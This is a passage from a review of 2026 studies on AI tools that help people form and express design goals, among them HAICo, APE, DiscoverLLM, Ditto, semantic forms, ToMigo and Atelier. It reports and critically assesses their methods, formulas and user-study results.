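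The researchers separately tested HAICo's instructions for associative thinking. They gave GPT-5 each of the 24 requests that participants had first typed into HAICo, three times with those instructions and three times with plainer ones. The plainer instructions also called for nine creative, diverse ideas from different angles, with no more than two per category. The associative instructions still produced significantly more varied ideas. This is a fair test of the wording, but it measured only variety. Nobody rated whether the extra variety made the ideas better or whether the connections to the task made sense.

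Twenty-one of the 24 participants came from computing, and none had formal training in art or design. Professional designers might need the cards less, or see more quickly how to use an odd one. People may also be able to get some of the benefit without HAICo. A few participants who used HAICo first then asked ChatGPT for ideas before requesting a picture, and eight participants intended to work that way in future. A version of ChatGPT with the associative instructions built in would be a stronger baseline.

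### Curators and authors

HAICo's users disagreed about whether the posters were theirs. Two felt they had less agency than with ChatGPT because they were guiding and selecting the system's ideas instead of thinking of the main concept themselves. Two others felt more in control with HAICo because the menus let them direct details. Another two felt little ownership with either tool and regarded AI pictures as inherently not their own. Several described the work as shared and did not mind that the system had contributed ideas.

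These answers are partly about different things. The people who felt like curators were talking about where the concept came from, and those who felt in control meant how precisely they could shape it. HAICo could easily reduce people's sense of ownership over the concept's origin while increasing their ownership through control. Wen and colleagues learned about both views only from interviews, so they don't know how common each one is or whether it affected the posters.

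Giving users more to do does not always help. *The Double-Edged Sword of Creative Control in Designer-AI Co-Creation* warns that designers may disengage if the AI has too much autonomy, but may be overloaded if they have to supervise everything by hand. Wen and colleagues suggest presenting the system's output as incomplete suggestions and leaving important decisions to the user. The fragments that Kocaballi and colleagues gave their designers are an extreme version of such suggestions, because the designers had to supply the missing parts themselves.

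People often form goals by choosing among ideas that others supply, as when they pick a dish from a menu or one of a designer's three proposals. Choosing an idea from the cards can likewise count as forming a goal, even if the user didn't think of it first. Thirteen participants found that the cards helped them get started, and one of them called the brainstorming crucial because people who set out to make something may not know at first what they want.

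Choosing among ideas helps with the gulf of envisioning if it leaves the person better able to judge the result. Suppose a student picks the cow because it interrupts people without scolding them. The student now has a standard and will reject a poster in which the cow looks stern. Another student might pick the same card because the cow is funny and the picture is nice, then accept any poster with a cow in it. Only the first student has closed the intentionality gap. The second is more like the person who typed "goddess" and kept drawing the faces that came back.

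The study's results can't distinguish between these students because the researchers counted how many ideas people explored but did not ask why they chose one or what would count as a failure. The user who moved from a forest path to Yosemite had clearly developed a new idea from a card, but that example is the paper's illustration of how HAICo works. Researchers could ask people to write down what the poster has to achieve before the full version appears, then see whether they reject posters that don't achieve it. They could also compare the finished posters with the cards, as the experiment on waiting times compared designs with an AI picture.

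Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear idea. One of them thought such cases were "actually very rare", but he had just spent two sessions on topics the researchers had chosen. A student who has pictured a particular poster for weeks would have little use for nine alternatives, though the menus might still help with the details.

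## Adaptive Prompt Elicitation and DiscoverLLM: systems that draw out the goal by asking

HAICo shows its menus only after the user has asked for a change. Human designers start asking questions much sooner, often by showing a client several pictures. Some systems from 2026 also take the initiative. They look for choices the user has left open and ask about them, mostly by offering alternatives.

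### How Adaptive Prompt Elicitation picks a question

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann et al., 2026) describes APE, a system that asks the user questions before it writes a prompt. In the paper's example, a user called Sarah types "an app icon for hiking". APE asks what the main visual element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. Sarah clicks the mountain, and APE adds it to an on-screen list of requirements and asks the next question. She can also type her own answer under "Other", edit the list, or generate the icon when she is ready.

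APE keeps a list of requirements, each stored as a feature and a value, such as "lighting: golden hour". The list starts with the requirements in the user's first prompt. A language model then proposes other features that could matter for the picture, such as facial expression and gaze direction for a portrait.

To estimate what the user may want, the language model also writes complete descriptions of the finished picture that fit the requirements so far. If half of them describe a flat icon and half describe a hand-drawn one, APE treats each style as 50% likely. After every answer, the model writes a new set of descriptions that fits the longer list of requirements.

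APE scores each possible question by how uncertain the answer is and how much it matters. For a question *q* about feature *v*, with possible answers *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, the score is

$$\text{EAUG}(q) = -\alpha_v \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(s_i) \log_2 p(s_i)$$

EAUG stands for expected alignment utility gain. The weight α*ᵥ* measures how strongly the feature affects the match between the picture and what the user wants. The rest is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, given here in bits. APE asks the question with the highest score.

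Suppose four looks for Sarah's icon are equally likely: flat and green, flat and orange, hand-drawn and green, or hand-drawn and orange. Together they carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. With a weight of 1, asking whether the icon should be flat or hand-drawn scores

$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The answer halves the possibilities, and a question about colour then decides among those that remain. If colour had a weight of only 0.5, APE would ask about style first. It would probably not ask about a border that 90% of the imagined icons lack, because that question scores only 0.47 bits even at full weight.

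For each possible answer, APE generates a sample picture. All the samples for one question share a seed and differ only in the feature being asked about, much like a row of pictures in DreamSheets. When the user asks for the final picture, a language model first writes guidelines for prompting the particular image generator, then follows them to turn the list into a prompt. One participant in the user study began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace. After six rounds, the prompt had 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture.

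### Simulated users, then 128 real ones

Wen and colleagues first tested APE on two benchmarks, with a language model acting as the user. The simulated user could see a target picture in DesignBench and had a full written description in IDEA-Bench, which contains professional design tasks. They compared APE with the original prompt, with automatic rewriting, and with a language model that asked questions without the formula.

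On IDEA-Bench, a measure of the similarity between the generated and target pictures rose from 0.471 with the original prompt to 0.513 with automatic rewriting, 0.596 with ordinary questions and 0.613 with APE. Most of the improvement came from asking any questions, and the extra 0.017 from the formula is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. On DesignBench, the same measure was about 0.67 without questions and 0.68 with them. However, APE tended to reach a good match after fewer questions than the version without the formula. The simulated users always knew what they wanted, so the tests measure only how well APE can discover a goal that already exists.

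The researchers recruited 128 people online for the user study and split them equally between APE and a prompt box. Each person did one of eight kinds of task, including logos, posters, fashion and interiors. They came up with their own idea and had up to 15 minutes to make the picture. Afterwards they rated how well the system had helped with each of Subramonyam and colleagues' three gaps, and with envisioning overall. Higher ratings mean more help. As in the DesignWeaver table, *P* is the chance that a random user of the new tool had the better result.

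| Average per participant | Prompt box | APE | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (1–7) | 4.45 | 5.48 | 68% |
| Instruction gap (1–7) | 5.09 | 5.85 | 75% |
| Intentionality gap (1–7) | 3.88 | 4.91 | 71% |
| Envisioning overall (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.59 | 65% |
| Rounds of image generation (fewer is better) | 8.06 | 4.88 | 65% |

On average, the four ratings add up to 21.84 for APE and 18.23 for the prompt box, which Wen and colleagues report as a 19.8% improvement. Because the lowest possible total is 4, it is more informative to express the difference as 15% of the available range. That is still a clear difference, and this is one of the few studies to measure help with the intentionality gap separately. However, participants rated the help themselves and did not write down their idea beforehand, so we can't tell whether the questions clarified the idea or replaced it.

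The smaller number of rounds does not include the sample pictures. APE's users answered an average of 10 or 11 questions, each with several pictures. They did not report a significantly higher workload than people who used the prompt box, but they found only 53% of the questions useful.

Experience with image generation seemed to matter less with APE. Among people who used the prompt box, those who generated images at least weekly gave total ratings averaging 19.73, compared with 17.56 for the others. With APE, both groups averaged about 21.8, perhaps because its questions supply some of what experienced users already know to ask for. However, the study was too small to establish that the benefit differed between the groups.

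### Changes people want but don't request

A chatbot can now build a small working interface, such as a budget planner, from a sentence or two. In doing so, it makes many decisions the user never mentioned. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, asked ten people to review interfaces for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. The researchers had generated these in advance with a commercial tool. Participants pointed out what they would change and said whether they would ask for each change.

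They came up with 332 changes. The largest group, 123, changed how a component behaved, for example by letting users enter their own values and see the result. Others concerned how the interface represented information, how much it showed at once, or whether a component should be there. People disagreed about what was wrong with the same pie chart of a budget. One wanted to click on a slice and see a smaller chart inside, while another wanted a plain list because "what to buy matters, not percentages".

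The total is weak evidence of how dissatisfied people normally are, since the researchers had told participants to look for changes. Their reasons for not requesting a change are more useful. Some thought the interface looked finished. One participant associated shadows and rounded edges with finished products and said plain boxes would have made him feel he could still change things. Another couldn't think of anything better after seeing one version, which is design fixation again, this time with software instead of pictures. Others knew what they wanted but feared that the system would redesign the whole page when they wanted to change only one corner, which is a capability gap.

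A single way of asking would not deal with all these reasons, so Kim and colleagues describe six ways in which a question can vary:

- *fidelity*: how finished the interface looks when the question appears;
- *saliency*: how noticeable the question is;
- *amount*: how much the system asks about at once;
- *frequency*: how often it asks, and whether an unanswered question returns;
- *assertiveness*: whether it hints, recommends something or insists on an answer;
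- *placement*: whether the question belongs to one element, a larger region or the whole interface.

Their prototype, Ditto, generates an interface and then has a language model list the design decisions behind it. Ditto drops the decisions that the user had already specified or that follow a clear convention, and attaches small marks to some of the others. In one example, a researcher wants to combine comments from several co-authors. Ditto asks which comments to gather and shows a rough sketch of a list. The researcher changes the list to a board with columns, and Ditto then builds the finished version, with more marks for changing individual parts.

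Twelve people used Ditto for three 25-minute sessions. They saw 330 marks and acted on 42% of them. They rated 63% of the preferences involved as ones that had emerged from seeing the mark and had not already been on their minds. One participant said he would probably have been satisfied with the original interface if he had not seen the alternatives.

That remark could mean that the marks revealed a better option he would have missed, or that they made him dissatisfied with something that was good enough. The study did not include a version without marks, and the researchers did not measure whether people's changes made the interfaces work better.

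### DiscoverLLM: training the model to offer options

APE and Ditto add questions to the screen, whereas *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Kim) keeps the ordinary chat box and trains the model behind it. The paper gives the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft seems wrong, so the user suggests "a unique tone". The model asks what kind, and the user doesn't know. The user realises that the essay should be personal but restrained only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

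To train a model for such conversations, the researchers needed simulated users who did not yet know what they wanted. They had a language model list the characteristics of finished works, such as stories, then make these gradually more general and arrange them in trees. A story's tree might start with "includes an animal", which branches to "includes a pet" and then "includes a cat". The simulated user begins with a few of the most general intents and can discover a more specific one only after discovering the one above it.

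Each intent is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. A simulated user who has discovered "pet" but not "cat" cannot ask for a cat, and it doesn't help if the model asks what kind of pet the story should have. If the model suggests a cat or writes a story with one, the user recognises the idea and can ask for it from then on. Near misses, such as a dog and a rabbit, may move "cat" from undiscovered to emerging, and the user can then hint at a different sort of pet.

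The model earns a reward for each reply:

$$R = \left(|I_{t+1}| - |I_t|\right) - \min\left(0.001 \times \max(0,\, L - 250),\; 1\right)$$

The first part is the number of intents the user discovered because of the reply. The second is a penalty for length, where *L* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply. A reply of 650 tokens that leads to two discoveries scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. A short question that the user cannot answer scores zero. Most of the training used these settings, but one later stage allowed 500 tokens before the penalty began.

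Kim and colleagues used the rewards to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In story writing, training raised Qwen's score for helping simulated users discover their intents from 35.2 to 45.2 out of 100, while instructing the untrained model to help users discover their intents raised it to 39.0. The same instruction made Llama worse at helping users with drawings, because it mostly asked open questions that the users could not answer. The trained models learned to offer several options while the user was vague and to develop one option once the user became more specific.

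Open questions failed partly because the researchers designed simulated users who could not answer them. DiscoverLLM kept its lead over the other models when the researchers varied the language model behind these users and some of the rules for discovery, but they kept the central assumption that users could not answer open questions. DiscoverLLM also did best in a separately designed test with users who knew exactly what they wanted, so its training helped with more than vague requests.

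In the user study, 75 participants wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen: the ordinary model, the ordinary model with the added instruction, or DiscoverLLM. The researchers did not tell them whether to start with a clear or vague goal. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns.

In the DiscoverLLM group, 84% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 7 or higher out of 10, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 72% for the model with the instruction. If the groups were about the same size, the lead over the ordinary model amounts to one or two people, which is weak evidence of an improvement. DiscoverLLM's users also finished at least as fast as the others, and their times varied less. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes on average across all groups, but the minimum of eight turns limited how much time a better model could save.

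The participants' comments suggest more of a difference than the percentages do. They found the ordinary model repetitive and its writing generic, and said the instructed model "wasted time" before starting. Some felt DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they were thinking. Others called its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

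### Will better models close the gulf?

The systems above address cases where the user has a goal that the request does not state, or has no specific goal yet. Both cases are separate from the instruction gap, where people who expect better models to solve the problem can point to real progress.

If Sarah has a flat green icon in mind but types only "an app icon for hiking", the model has to infer the rest. It may have data from earlier conversations showing that she likes green, or data showing that most hiking clubs use flat icons. Either fact makes some looks more likely, so a better model can often make a better guess. But if all four looks are still equally likely given the information the model has, interpreting her prompt more skillfully won't reveal which one she means. The model then has to ask her, show her several looks, or guess and be wrong three times out of four.

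Automatic rewriting helped only slightly in APE's tests, which fits this argument. But the tests don't show how well current models would do. Stronger models may guess better, and the simulated user's goal came from a benchmark, so the model couldn't draw on any knowledge of the user's life.

If Sarah has never thought about style, a model that stores everything she ever told it still has no answer to retrieve. It may predict which of ten icons she would like best if she saw all ten, and that could be very useful. But if it shows her only that icon, she can't know that she would have preferred it to the other nine. The intentionality gap is still open, though she may be happy with the icon, and that may be good enough for an app used by a small hiking club.

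DiscoverLLM is a better model in another sense, since it helps people form a goal instead of just guessing one. This weakens any claim that only a new interface can help. A model that answers with three contrasting story openings offers alternatives in the chat window, much as Luminate does on a map. Text alternatives fit in an ordinary reply, but pictures and layouts need to appear side by side, so the interface still has to make room for them.

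The existing studies cannot show which remedy works better. The DiscoverLLM study used models far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, and the APE study compared a full interview with a plain prompt box. Researchers could compare the remedies by giving people one of the strongest current models in an ordinary chat, with and without visual questions, and asking them to work on something they need. They would also have to record how settled each person's goal was at the start, since people with a settled goal may need different help from those still forming one.

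### When the options become the goal

DiscoverLLM distinguishes discovering an intent from constructing one. In its simulation, the user already leans towards a cat, and the model's suggestion makes the user aware of that preference. Real users may have no preference yet and form one from whatever the model mentions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model then has more influence over the result, and that their training does not represent this case.

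As with HAICo's cards, the choice does not show why the user made it. Sarah might click the mountain because she had pictured one or because it is the first acceptable option, and APE records the same requirement either way. Its formula assumes that an answer removes all uncertainty about the feature, which is reasonable in the first case but much less so in the second.

Kim and colleagues checked all 75 conversations for users who changed their minds and found real reversals in only four. This supports their simplifying assumption that users rarely drop an intent once they have discovered it. It does not show that users had those preferences before the conversation, because someone who adopts a suggestion may stick to it too. A better test would repeat a question later with the options reordered or some of them replaced. Users who took the first acceptable option should be more likely to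 change their answer than those with a settled preference.

Users mostly choose from the options they are offered. They selected one of the system's own alternatives in 79% of the actions that expressed a preference at Ditto's marks. In the APE study, people used "Other" for fewer than 5% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 never used it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options may have covered most preferences, and also that typing an answer takes more effort than clicking a picture. Neither study can separate these explanations.

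A system can also steer people through the questions it leaves out. APE's formula measures the language model's uncertainty about the user, not the user's own uncertainty. If nearly all the imagined hiking icons show mountains, a question about the main element gets a low score and may never appear, even though Sarah's club might walk along canals. Wen and colleagues warn that the model's picture of the user may contain cultural and aesthetic biases. Users can correct the list of requirements only if they notice the problem, and an assumption that never reaches the list is especially easy to miss.

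Some simple changes would reduce this influence. A "no preference" button would stop the system from recording a weak choice as a requirement. An occasional question about something the model predicts with high confidence would expose some of its assumptions, though it would often waste the user's time.

### What asking costs

Several of APE's users wanted to skip questions or go back, and some found the series too long. A system could use the formula to shorten the series by stopping once every remaining question scores below some limit. That limit would be hard to choose, since someone designing a business logo may welcome 20 questions and someone making a birthday card may not want any.

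Ditto's users acted on 24% of the marks the first time they saw them, but on only 13–15% when an ignored mark appeared again. A lower rate is to be expected for marks people had already passed over, though they may also have grown tired of being asked. People acted on half of the marks that interrupted them and 37% of the quieter ones, though some found the more noticeable marks annoying. One participant wanted "better questions, not more questions".

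The researchers conclude that the right way of asking depends more on the person than on the task. Differences between people accounted for 48% of the variation in how often users acted on marks, and differences between tasks for 3%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 12 people and only three tasks, random numbers would give about 31% and 6% on average, and the reported differences were not statistically significant. In a follow-up with three of the participants over three or four days, all three preferred a single profile of how they liked to be asked, which they could adjust for particular tasks. The design is sensible, but three people are too few to establish that most users would want it.

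Questions can also have a drawback that users do not notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half answered two multiple-choice questions before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half received one straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement visible on the screen.

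People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and most did not find answering a burden. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted faults more often in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in other parts (43%).

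For example, one task was to have a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether users wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to install it themselves, the assistant might then recommend a lock that fit this preference but would take two weeks to arrive. The installation may have seemed settled because the assistant had followed their answer.

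These results are a reason for caution about APE's high ratings. Both studies based their questions on the same three gaps, and Zheng and colleagues found that people can feel better understood even when two of the three recommendations they receive are faulty. The recommendations did fit people's stated preferences better after the questions, so the feeling had some basis. But the Zheng study cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

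Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should take particular care when checking the parts they asked about, and should prompt users to compare the result with their requirements. In the lock example, the assistant would check the delivery date as soon as the user chose to do the installation.

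## Semantic forms and concept graphs: editing a plan before the result is made

Questions address one choice at a time, so people can lose sight of the others, as they did with the smart lock that would arrive too late. An *intermediate representation* shows the choices together. It is an editable description, such as a form or graph, that comes between the user's request and the finished output. Sketches and HAICo's generated menus partly do this, but a form or graph can cover the whole plan and stay on screen during the work.

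Such a plan can show people which decisions exist, which ones the model has made for them, and what else a change would affect. An empty "tone of voice" field shows the user that there is a choice to make. If the model fills it in with "cheerful", the user can object before reading a full page in that tone.

### A form for designing a screen

Several companies sell tools that turn a description into a working web page or app screen, and they publish advice on writing the description. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, collected 907 pieces of this advice from six services, of which 601 were guidelines and 306 were example prompts. They sorted the kinds of information that users are told to provide into 17 fields at four levels:

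- *Product*: what the product is, who will use it, and why it exists;
- *Design system*: style, colour, typography, mood, the tone of the writing, and visual properties such as spacing;
- *Feature*: what a screen does, what it contains, and how it organises that content;
- *Component*: the type of each element, such as a button, with its text, its properties, its states, and what happens when someone clicks on it.

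The fields depend on one another. If the target user changes from young professionals to older adults, the font size should probably change, and the colour contrast, the amount of information on the screen and the navigation might change too. A user who writes a prompt has to remember all of these connections.

Park and colleagues built a system around this form. Suppose the owner of a guesthouse types, "Make a booking page. Most of our guests are retired couples, and it should look trustworthy." GPT-5 sorts the request into the form's fields and leaves most of them empty. Before anything is generated, the owner can ask for a graph of how the fields relate. Green lines join values that fit together, orange lines mark conflicts, and dashed blue lines point to fields that need a value.

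The system draws a dashed line from "retired couples" to typography and suggests larger type, which the owner accepts. The owner then enters "photos and prices of all 20 rooms" as the content. An orange line shows that this conflicts with large type on a single screen, so the owner chooses to show three rooms at a time and leaves the colour blank. The system sends the partly filled form to v0, a commercial model that writes web pages, and v0 fills in whatever the owner left unspecified.

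Next, the owner clicks "Analyze". GPT-5 examines the page's code and a screenshot, then adds the decisions it finds to the form in blue:

| Level | From the sentence | Added by the owner | Read from the finished page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | guesthouse booking for retired couples | – | – |
| **Design system** | trustworthy | larger type | navy and white |
| **Feature** | book a room | three rooms at a time | cheapest room first |
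| **Component** | – | – | a countdown that holds the room for ten minutes |

The owner had never thought about a countdown, but sees it in the list and decides that the page should not hurry anyone. When the owner changes that field, the system sends v0 the old value, the new value and the existing code, with an instruction to keep everything else the same. v0 still rewrites the whole page, so other parts can change by accident.

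The details of this page are invented, but the countdown shows how the form could help someone develop a goal. The owner might have noticed the countdown on the page anyway, but a list makes it harder to miss. A list is also easier to trust when it comes from the finished page. *Design Theater* (2026) found that roughly one in four of the design reasons that five such tools gave users for their own work did not show up in the interface. GPT-5 avoids some of this problem by inspecting the page, but its explanations of why v0 chose a colour are still guesses. One participant in Park and colleagues' study asked what evidence these explanations were based on.

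### Fourteen practitioners compare the form with a chat

Park and colleagues recruited eight designers, three software engineers and three product managers. Each participant used the form and a baseline chat tool that could expand their prompts. v0 generated the screens in both conditions. Participants followed detailed requirements for some screens and had more freedom with others, and they had to revise each screen at least three times. They rated the tools on seven-point scales.

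| Average rating | Chat | Form | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me think the task through | 3.93 | 6.14 | 0.002 |
| Output easy to interpret | 3.86 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Transparency | 3.79 | 5.64 | 0.004 |
| Collaboration | 4.43 | 6.00 | 0.005 |
| Control | 3.86 | 5.64 | 0.006 |
| Able to express intent | 4.64 | 5.93 | 0.008 |
| Tool understood my intent | 4.36 | 5.79 | 0.010 |
| Easy to modify | 3.71 | 6.00 | 0.010 |
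| Changes came out as intended | 4.21 | 5.57 | 0.032 |
| Result matched my goal | 4.86 | 5.64 | 0.045 |

The researchers do not mention correcting for the number of tests. A standard correction for ten tests (Holm's method) would leave the first eight differences significant but not the last two. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the form helped people think and understand than that it helped them get the screen they wanted. Nobody judged the screens blind. Participants gave one set of ratings for both kinds of task, so we can't tell from the scores whether the form helped more when the goal was open.

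In interviews, 11 of the 14 participants valued the flags on empty fields. One product manager wanted a brighter design but didn't know which one, and took the colours the system suggested based on the target user and goal. Nine liked being able to change one part and leave the rest alone. With the chat, five had seen a small request alter something unrelated. For example, a change to the top of the page also altered the buttons at the bottom.

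### ToMigo: a graph of what the user seems to want

Park and colleagues based their form on advice from software companies. In *ToMigo*, Hegemann, Wen and colleagues (2026), including Subramonyam of the gulf of envisioning paper, instead started from what ordinary people say about pictures they like. They asked 100 people in the United States to choose three pictures as inspiration for a birthday invitation and explain how a designer should use each one. From half of the responses, they derived ten types of design decision, including mood, art style, motifs, composition and colours.

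ToMigo uses these types to build a graph. Each *node* is one decision, such as "art style: cartoon illustration with bold outlines". Each *link* runs from a decision to one it supports, usually from a detail to a broader aim, and includes a reason. In the researchers' example, a user wants a cartoon-style cover for a book of magic tricks and uploads five pictures of magicians. The reason on the link from the bright blue background to the cartoon style might be that such colours are typical of cartoons.

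To build the graph, a language model first describes each picture as a small graph. It then combines these with the written brief, and must quote evidence from the user's material for every node it includes. Repetition counts as evidence, so the graph includes sparkles, which appear in several of the magician pictures, even though the brief does not ask for them.

Users see the nodes as a panel of text boxes, with the reasons for the links behind an information icon. They can rewrite, add or delete a box, or lock one so that the model doesn't change it. They can also type a message. If they ask for more sparkles, the model rewrites the node for secondary motifs and checks whether any other node no longer fits. Sparkles probably affect nothing else, but a switch from cartoon to photorealism would probably require new textures and colours too. Users can then generate a new picture from the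 graph, apply a single node to the existing picture, or have ToMigo find and correct every place where the picture and the graph differ.

In the first study, people recruited online wrote short briefs for designs such as posters and logos and uploaded four to six pictures for each. Before seeing any output, they listed the features they wanted, which the researchers withheld from the system. This produced 280 usable design ideas. Participants gave the graphs an average of 4.22 out of 5 for how well they matched their ideas. But pictures made from the graphs scored 3.98, about the same as the 4.02 for pictures the same image generator made without a graph. A statistical test confirmed that any difference was smaller than 0.15 points.

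A plain brief therefore worked as well as the graph for a first picture. The image generator's software rewrote and expanded short prompts in both conditions, so the graph may have added little beyond this. Participants rated the graph itself only after seeing a picture made from it, which may have influenced their idea of what they had wanted, so that rating needs some caution.

About 16% of the features people listed were unrelated to their briefs, contradicted them, or were only weakly implied by them. Hegemann and colleagues take this as a sign that intentions evolve. People wrote the lists after searching for inspiring pictures, so the search may well have given them new ideas. Or they may have had these features in mind from the start and left them out of a short brief.

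### Three questions about ToMigo, answered separately

In the second study, Hegemann and colleagues examined how people work with the graph. They recruited 32 people and excluded one whose answers contradicted each other. Each of the others used either ToMigo or a similar screen with an ordinary chat. Participants brought their own design idea, with at least four pictures, and worked on it for up to 15 minutes. They then rated pairs of statements about the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps and about envisioning overall.

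The study provides no measured evidence that ToMigo brought the results closer to what people wanted. ToMigo scored significantly higher only on the capability gap, where average agreement that the tool helped people work out how to generate the best possible design was 3.88 with ToMigo and 3.07 with the chat. If the groups had 16 and 15 people, which would fit these averages, a random ToMigo user agreed more than a random chat user 75% of the time. But with eight statements, there is up to an 8% chance of at least one result this strong even if the tools are equally good. In interviews, ToMigo's users described checking the boxes to make sure that the model had understood them. One ticked off what it "got right" as if reading a sticky note.

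Whether ToMigo helped people develop their intent is the question most relevant to forming a goal, and the evidence that it did comes from interviews. Ratings for the intentionality gap did not differ significantly, though a study of 31 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Several ToMigo users said that the boxes and the system's questions drew their attention to things they had not considered, such as textures. One said they would not have thought about art style without a box for it. The changes were mostly to details. For example, a participant who already had a clear idea for a poster used ToMigo to work out the details, "not the overall concept".

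The clearest change of goal in the interviews came from the chat group. One participant had planned a picture of a beach bar, but after seeing the first result, decided the bar was neither beautiful nor realistic and ended up wanting to express a relaxing atmosphere. So a finished picture can prompt people to rethink the whole idea, while a list of ten kinds of decision may lead them to focus on filling it in.

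Ratings for the instruction gap, the difficulty of communicating intent, did not differ significantly either, but the interviews give stronger evidence that the boxes helped. Participants borrowed terms from the boxes and edited them, for example by changing "vivid" to "desaturated". One said they arrived at the phrase "layered composition" by editing a filled-in "composition" box, and would not have done so from an empty one. DesignWeaver's tags supply words in a similar way. Some participants still preferred to type. Two found the number of boxes overwhelming, and another thought it was easier, in the time available, to tell the chat what they wanted.

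### Turning a described edit into a lasting control

A plan can also stay useful after the image is made. Someone who asks an image model to make the leaves in a photograph "pop" gets a new photograph, and has to write another prompt if the effect is too strong. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) presents Atelier, which provides sliders for such a request. Amin also led the work on PromptCanvas, which did something similar for text.

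For the leaves, a language model examines the photograph, picks suitable operations from a fixed list of ordinary editing tools, and proposes starting values. The user gets two controls, "Leaf contrast" and "Crisp detail", which each change several settings at once. In the researchers' example, raising "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 raises the contrast setting from 20 to 49 and the whites from 8 to 41, and lowers the blacks from −12 to −44. The user can open the control and adjust any of these settings separately, after which the main slider no longer changes that setting.

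These operations calculate the new image directly instead of generating one, so the same values always produce the same result. The controls stay on a canvas next to the picture. Users can return to them, limit them to one object, or connect them to a second photograph.

Twelve people with intermediate or professional editing skills used Atelier with and without the suggested controls, for up to 20 minutes each. Both versions had the full set of manual tools. Amin and colleagues report that 11 preferred the version with suggestions and one had no preference. That version scored higher for exploration on the Creativity Support Index (16.58 versus 13.75 out of 20), but the overall score did not differ significantly. People also changed settings themselves more than twice as often per minute when they had suggestions. Part of that increase may come from how changes were counted, because moving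 one suggested slider can change several settings.

Participants nevertheless felt less in control with the suggestions. They could adjust, remove or ignore every slider, but the model selected which ones to offer, and participants often didn't know why. One admitted to getting "hooked" on the suggestions and thinking less. The study compared the sliders with manual editing, so it can't show whether they are better than typing another prompt. Participants were told what to correct in two of the three tasks, so they could explore what they wanted only in the last one.

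Other systems make sliders for changes that ordinary editing tools cannot produce. *UniSlider* (2026) aims to make equal steps on a slider look like equal changes in the picture, which would help with T-DIG users' complaint that its strength slider was poorly calibrated. *SliderEdit++* (2026) turns editing instructions into one or more sliders that users can combine with little interference between them. With *SemanticSlider3D* (2026), users make their own sliders for 3D objects, but in a study with six people each slider took an average of 12 minutes to build. People who are still deciding what to vary are unlikely to wait that long to try each idea.

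### When a form asks too early

*Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against starting with a form. In the study, 24 designers and product managers explored ideas for two new apps. For one app, they used Stitch, a Google tool that turns a prompt into polished screens. For the other, they used MindSpan, a prototype that began with four required boxes for the context, the user, the goal and the user's tasks. MindSpan then offered a panel of design questions, each with several answers, and finally drew rough screens.

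Participants rated the two ways of starting on four seven-point scales, including how clearly they could express their requirements and whether the input made them consider aspects they might have missed. The ratings did not differ significantly on any scale. In interviews, 19 of the 24 participants preferred to start with an open prompt, and ten found the form difficult or felt unready for it. One product manager did not want to think about such things "before visualizing something", and another participant had ideas that did not fit any of the boxes. On average, participants spent 5.9 of their 18.1 minutes in MindSpan filling in the form.

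Some participants found the form useful for the same reason that others disliked it. One had not distinguished the user's tasks from the user's goals until they had to enter both. MindSpan also scored higher than Stitch for comparing alternatives (a median of 5.5 versus 3.5) and for raising ideas that people would not have had (5.5 versus 4). These questions were about the whole workflow, so the panel of options probably contributed more to the scores than the four boxes did. With Stitch, people tended to stay with their first design, and no one started again with a new prompt.

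Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem is less the structure itself than having to provide all of it before seeing a result. They propose letting people start with an open-ended request and add structure gradually, but they did not test this. The semantic form already works roughly this way, since the guesthouse owner can type a sentence and leave most fields blank. This may be why Park and colleagues' participants liked their form more than Chen and colleagues' participants liked theirs, although the studies also differed in their tasks and in the tools they compared.

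*reComposer* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype planning assistant from Apple that lists its assumptions and divides a picture into elements such as subject, composition and palette. Many of these elements show a preview image, whereas ToMigo's nodes contain only text. ReComposer also lets people choose how firmly to decide each element, using a dial that sets its influence to "none", "guide", "strong" or "locked". For example, an illustrator can lock the composition and leave the model free to reinterpret the subject.

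Eight professionals from the researchers' own organisation used ReComposer and a chat to make pictures they needed at work. They answered the planner's questions about things that mattered to them and skipped the rest. An engineer who considered themselves bad with colours left the palette to the model. One designer noticed that the model had assumed a three-dimensional drawing style, realised a flat one would be better, and changed it.

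The same study shows that a finished picture can replace a person's original goal. A marketing manager first described an image in a clay style, but forgot to mention clay in the chat and got a different style. The manager kept revising that picture and remembered the clay only when the researchers pointed it out. A visible entry for style would have made the mistake easier to catch. These observations come from sessions with only a few colleagues.

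### Whose categories are they?

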